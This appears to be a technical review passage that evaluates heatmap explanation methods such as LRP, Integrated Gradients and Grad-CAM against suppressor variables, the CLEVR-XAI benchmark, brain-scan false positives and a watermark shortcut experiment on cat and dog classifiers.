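*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target. By this standard, the gradient and LRP-0 both wrongly credit $x_2$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists gradient methods, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition among methods that wrongly credit suppressors. It states that their scores reduce to the weights in a linear model. This is true of the gradient but not of LRP-0, whose scores also depend on the input. The criticism still applies to LRP-0, because it gives the suppressor a nonzero score whenever there is noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-feature example and extends the concern beyond linear models.

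A user may confuse a suppressor with a confounded feature, which predicts the label only because something else affects both. For example, a watermark may predict the label "dog" because the photographer who adds it mostly takes pictures of dogs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that heatmap methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounded features. An engineer who mistakes a suppressor for a harmful shortcut might remove it and make the model worse.

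Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, by contrast, measure a feature's importance by how much the score falls without it, whether or not the feature is related to the label. In the linear example with inputs 4 and 3, setting the first input to zero lowers the score from 1 to −3, a fall of 4. Setting the second to zero raises the score from 1 to 4, which counts as a fall of −3. These are exactly the LRP-0 values, so this standard marks the LRP-0 map as fully correct even though the other standard marks it as wrong.

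A heatmap meant to explain a score should mark $x_2$, because the score depends on it, but a marked feature may carry no information about the class. A correct map of the network's calculation may therefore include healthy brain regions, which could mislead a medical researcher who wants to know where a disease shows. Removal tests can't settle whether a map should mark suppressors such as $x_2$, because removing a suppressor changes the score, so maps that mark it do better on the test.

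### Questions about coloured shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced a benchmark in which a question determines which part of an image matters. Each of its 10,000 computer-generated images shows 3 to 10 shapes on a grey surface. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a good heatmap should mark that sphere and not the other shapes. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that also involve comparisons, positions or counting.

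The network has four convolutional layers for the image and a separate part that processes the question. Dense layers then combine the question with every pair of positions in the last feature maps. The network answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies on the right object. Rank accuracy is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, counting only as many pixels as the object contains. If the object covers 200 pixels and 140 of the top 200 are on it, the rank accuracy is 0.7. The right object covers an average of about 430 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a map that spread its values evenly would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

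The table gives the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column counts everything on any object, not just the right one.

| Method | Mass, right object | Rank, right object | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
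| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP did clearly best when it used the z+ rule in the hidden layers and the bounded rule for pixels, but very poorly when it used LRP-ε in every layer. Other methods were just as sensitive to their settings. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black reference image, and deconvolution fell almost to zero when its ReLU rule also covered the dense layers. The scaling of the pixels probably hurt gradient × input, because the grey background had values well above zero.

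Arras and colleagues chose each method's best settings on the same questions that produced these scores, which favours methods with more settings to try. They then kept those settings for the complex questions, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. By the strictest definition of the relevant objects, mass accuracy was 0.82 for LRP, 0.65 for guided backpropagation, 0.45 for the gradient and 0.17 for deconvolution. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain LRP's large lead, although the test was not fully independent because it used the same images.

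Object size matters more. When the object covered over 1,000 pixels, the gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82, while LRP's rose only from 0.85 to 0.91. Most of LRP's advantage on this measure therefore comes from smaller objects, where faint noise across a large background can add up to more than the signal. Nearly all the mass results use squared values, which reduce the weight of faint noise. If an object pixel has a value of 2 and a background pixel 1, squaring raises the object's share from 67 to 80 percent. LRP also leads on rank accuracy, which squaring doesn't affect.

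All these scores assume that the network uses the object in the question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, since only the object itself shows its colour, and the scores were similar. The assumption can fail when the network answers wrongly. In one picture, the network answered "brown" for a yellow ball, apparently using a nearby brown cylinder instead. Every method scored zero, though the maps may well have correctly marked what the network used. The main results therefore include only correct answers.

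*XAI-Units* (2025) argues more generally that a known answer in synthetic data is trustworthy only for a handcrafted model, because different models can solve the same task in different ways. The network in CLEVR-XAI compares pairs of positions and may use other objects to work out which sphere is the tiny one. If so, a perfect map would put some relevance on those objects and score below 1.

The benchmark also doesn't rebut the criticism that the z+ rule produces maps that don't depend on the class. Arras and colleagues say they could not confirm that this problem harms the maps of their 12-layer network. But changing the question changes the activations in the forward pass, so the map can move to another object even if the backward pass doesn't depend on the answer. To test class sensitivity, they would have had to explain both "rubber" and "metal" for the same question, but they explained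 only the answer the network gave.

They also see a conflict with the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, because guided backpropagation beat the gradient and Grad-CAM came last. Coarse resolution is a simpler explanation for Grad-CAM's result, at least in part. The network's last feature maps have only 7 by 7 positions, each covering about 330 pixels of the image, while the small target objects average 189 pixels, so Grad-CAM could not have outlined these objects even with perfect information about the network.

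The benchmark comes from the LRP group, so a test by other researchers is especially useful here.

### False alarms on brain scans

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) found nearly the opposite on brain scans. Its tasks depend on features of known brain structures, such as the volume of the hippocampus, so relevance outside those structures counts as a false positive. The study tested four LRP composites, which combined LRP-ε with either the α2β1 or the z+ rule, with or without the flat rule for the input. The table shows the false positive rates.

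| Task | ε and α2β1 | ε, α2β1 and flat | ε and z+ | ε, z+ and flat | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the pallidum | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Brightness of the putamen | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Volume of the caudate | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

SmoothGrad had almost no false positives, while every composite had many. The flat rule helped in every case, but a large gap always remained. This is a strong reason not to assume that LRP's success on photographs or coloured shapes carries over to other images.

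These false positive rates don't show how much of the correct structure each method found, because a map that marked almost nothing would also score near zero. The suppressor problem applies here too. A network might compare a structure's brightness with that of its surroundings, and the test would then count relevance on the surroundings as an error even though it correctly describes the network.

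### The horse and the photographer's watermark

LRP's best-known success is a case where nobody had arranged in advance which feature the network would use. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues, most of whom had co-written the original LRP paper, examined a classifier that told horses from cars. The LRP map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recount in *Feature salience*. Lapuschkin's team concluded that the classifier had learned to use the watermark and that LRP had exposed this.

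People call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The example suggests that heatmaps can help find shortcuts that high test accuracy conceals.

Clark and colleagues ask whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had learned nothing from it. A watermark is bright and has sharp edges, so it might stand out in a heatmap for that reason alone.

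They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80 percent of dogs and 20 percent of cats had a translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was unrelated to the animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version and computed heatmaps for every test photograph with and without the watermark.

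The methods were deconvolution, LRP-ε, α2β1, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, a related method that estimates Shapley values from gradients. Clark and colleagues divided the average magnitude on the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 2 means the average watermark pixel gets twice as much importance as the average pixel in the image. The table gives the ratios for cats with and without the watermark, and includes an edge detector for comparison.

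| Method | Confounded in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 / 1.10 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 2.38 / 1.16 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
| α2β1 | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 |

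Every method highlighted the watermark, whatever its role in training. Across all the networks, its presence in the photograph explained between 45 percent (deconvolution) and 67 percent (LRP-ε) of the variance in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been confounded or balanced in training explained only 2 or 3 percent. Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly reflect how visually striking a feature is rather than what the network learned about it.

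The 3 percent figure excludes the networks trained without watermarks, whose maps gave the watermark the most importance. With these networks included, training explained between 8 percent of the variance for LRP-ε and 31 percent for deconvolution. So training did affect the maps, but not in a way that would help someone find shortcuts.

### Brightness, edges and pixel values

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding of the images, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, while Deconvolution and α2β1 still gave it more.

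The LRP-ε result makes sense if ε is small, because the map is then close to gradient × input. The watermark brightens the pixels, which raises their values under the usual encoding and lowers them under the reversed one, and the relevance changes with those values. Much of what LRP-ε showed was therefore the pixel values. This explanation doesn't work for deconvolution, which never multiplies by the image. Clark and colleagues suggest that deconvolution and α2β1 respond mainly to edges.

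They found a similar pattern with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, encoded by hue, lightness and saturation. For every method except deconvolution, brightening a photograph raised the importance of the lightness channel and darkening it lowered it, whether or not lightness had been a clue to the class in training. Deconvolution gave lightness extra importance in both brightened and darkened photographs, but only if lightness had been a clue, as a method for finding shortcuts should. This was a rare success for deconvolution, which did badly on CLEVR-XAI.

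### Did the watermark affect the networks?

Highlighting the watermark is an error only if the watermark doesn't affect the network's output. The accuracy figures suggest that the watermark often did affect the output. These figures are AUROC scores, which give the probability, in percent, that the network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

| Watermark in training | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it on half of each | Tested without it |
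|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The scores of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when most of the dog images had a watermark. The unfamiliar watermark evidently interfered with classification, and perhaps made the networks more likely to classify dogs as cats, since they did better when watermarks were equally common on both animals. The high importance their maps give the watermark may therefore be correct. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark's novelty may contribute, but still treat these maps as evidence that the heatmaps reflect the image more than the network.

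The balanced networks are better evidence for their case. The watermark hardly changed these networks' accuracy, yet LRP-ε gave it a ratio of 1.76, not much below the 1.97 for confounded networks, whose accuracy depended heavily on it. A balanced network may still process the watermark to cancel its effect on the animal underneath, as the linear model does with $x_2$. The model-based standard would then justify giving the watermark some importance, but the map still would not help readers tell a harmless correction from a harmful shortcut.

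Signs might have helped to tell confounded networks from balanced ones, but Clark and colleagues used only magnitudes. Suppose two watermark pixels contribute 2 and 2 to the dog score in one network, and 2 and −2 in another. The watermark adds 4 to the score in the first network and nothing in the second, but the magnitudes are the same. For LRP, the natural test would have been to sum the signed relevance over the watermark, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would have worked.

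The study also leaves out the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP composites, so it can't show whether sensitivity maps have the same problem. Clark and colleagues used one type of small network for each task and default settings for the heatmaps. They defend the defaults by arguing that users rarely have a known answer to tune against, which is a fair point about practice.

The maps also missed half of the shortcut. In the confounded collection, a watermark was evidence for a dog and its absence was evidence for a cat. But when the watermark was absent, the maps gave the area where it would have been only about average importance, even for the confounded networks.

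The horse example is therefore weaker evidence for LRP than it seemed. A bright watermark in a heatmap may be worth checking, but it doesn't show that the network uses the watermark to identify the class. An engineer can test this by adding the watermark to other photographs and seeing whether the scores consistently move toward one class.

Clark and colleagues go further and describe the maps as largely independent of the model. They also warn that heatmap methods can score too well on benchmarks where the right answer stands out visually. In CLEVR-XAI, all the shapes stand out from the grey surface, so an edge detector couldn't pick out the one a question is about. The right object makes up about 16 percent of the object pixels on average, yet it received roughly 89 percent of the relevance that LRP put on objects. The share is about 74 percent for the gradient and 62 percent for deconvolution.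 Visual prominence alone can't produce such figures, so at least on that task, the maps must reflect how the network processed the question.
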